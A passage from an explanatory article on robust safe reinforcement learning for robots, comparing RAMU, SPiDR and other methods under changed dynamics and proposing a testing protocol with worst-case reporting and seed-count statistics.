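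Combined disturbances were much harder for the policies to handle. Chen and colleagues took their strongest online and offline methods and changed the dynamics, timing and other factors together, using ranges from earlier robotics work. Both methods fell below half their normal score. Of the individual factors, changed dynamics reduced scores the most. Delay had the second-largest effect on Hopper, reducing its score by about two-thirds, because it falls if it corrects its balance too late. For a robot arm pushing an object, moving the goal had the second-largest effect, reducing the score by about a quarter.

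### Outside tests of safety, and real robots

Wan and colleagues, who have a rival method, adapted RAMU to Safe-Control-Gym, a set of simulated cart and drone tasks, and tested it with ten seeds. The table shows their results with changed physical parameters. Each cell gives the average return followed by the share of violations. PPO-Lagrangian and CUP are safe-learning algorithms without added robustness.

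| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 87, 27% | 50, 30% | 86, 20% |
| Cart and pole, tracking | 91, 21% | 77, 18% | 79, 14% |
| Drone, holding position | 142, 28% | 117, 14% | 120, 17% |
| Drone, tracking | 203, 58% | 152, 12% | 123, 31% |

RAMU had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on all four tasks, which supports the original finding, but it also had lower returns. On the drone, CUP, which has no protection against changed dynamics, had fewer violations than RAMU, so the choice of underlying algorithm can matter more than the robust addition. When a sustained disturbance altered the commands of a drone holding its position, RAMU did worse than all three non-robust algorithms in the study, with a return of 28 and violations of 59 percent. RAMU stretches and shrinks recorded movements in training, which may be poor preparation for such a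 disturbance. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

The hardware evidence comes from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which trains policies in many randomised simulators rather than a single environment. These policies met their safety constraints on two real robotic platforms without any training on the real robots, while ordinary domain randomisation often fails to do so. SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ, which steers the policy away from situations that the simulators predict poorly.

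The reason for the penalty is a bound on the real cost. It is at most the average cost in simulation plus

γL/(1 − γ) × the average transport distance between simulated and real next states,

where L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 1 centimetre and L = 0.1 per centimetre, the second term is about 10. An engineer rarely knows L or the real error, so SPiDR uses the simulators' disagreement as a substitute. This works less well if all the simulators make the same mistake. If none of them models a wet floor, they can agree perfectly about a step that ends in a fall.

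Chen and colleagues compared SPiDR with a version of RAMU on a simulated humanoid and a simulated arm opening a drawer. RAMU trained only in the normal environment, while SPiDR trained across varied physics. Only these two methods kept both performance and safety high on both tasks, and SPiDR did best. Domain randomization and SPiDR each opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of attempts, but SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain 84 percent of the time, while domain randomization never did.

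That comparison is encouraging for training in one environment, but it was done in simulation. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues included OTP, so the evidence for its 87 percent figure still comes from the original experiments.

### A test protocol

The engineer should fix the radius, the training length and the rule for choosing a final policy before looking at any test results. Any changed environments used for tuning should differ from those in the final test. The comparison should include the same algorithm without robustness, with equal tuning and training time. It should also include at least one other safe-learning algorithm, since CUP did so well on the drone.

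Test ranges should be based on measurements where possible. For a two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues took a delay of 83 milliseconds from hardware logs and tested shorter and longer delays. For the walking robot, the range might be based on the heaviest recorded load, with some tests well above it to find the load at which the policy fails.

Several parameters should change together. Five parameters with five values each make 3,125 combinations, so drawing combinations at random and then searching near the worst ones is more practical than testing them all. If 59 random environments produce no failure, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the policy fails in fewer than 5 percent of environments drawn the same way. This guarantee does not cover kinds of disturbance left out of the draw, so the test should also include some that the uncertainty set excludes, such as sideways pushes,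 delays, false sensor readings and changes partway through a run. By measuring each environment's distance from the training model, the engineer can report results separately for environments inside and outside the set.

An average over environments can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose one policy has a cost of 90 in each of ten environments, and another has a cost of 20 in nine of them and 400 in the tenth. The second policy has the lower average, 58, but it exceeds a budget of 100 in one environment. A test report should therefore give the result for the worst environment as well as the average, and the share of individual runs that exceed the budget. Because results are noisy, the worst measured result usually overstates how badly the policy does in that environment, so the engineer should test the worst few environments again with fresh runs.

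Five seeds are too few to show that training is reliable. If all five policies are safe, the true share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 20 safe policies out of 20, the limit falls to 14 percent. An engineer who will use only one policy can put more effort into testing that one, but should then choose it before the final test, because picking the best of 20 policies by test score makes the winner look better than it is.

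On the real robot, the engineer can start with the normal load and a harness to catch falls, then add weight in small steps. The engineer can also use logs from these runs to measure how far the real dynamics are from the training model and to check whether the simulated tests covered the right range.
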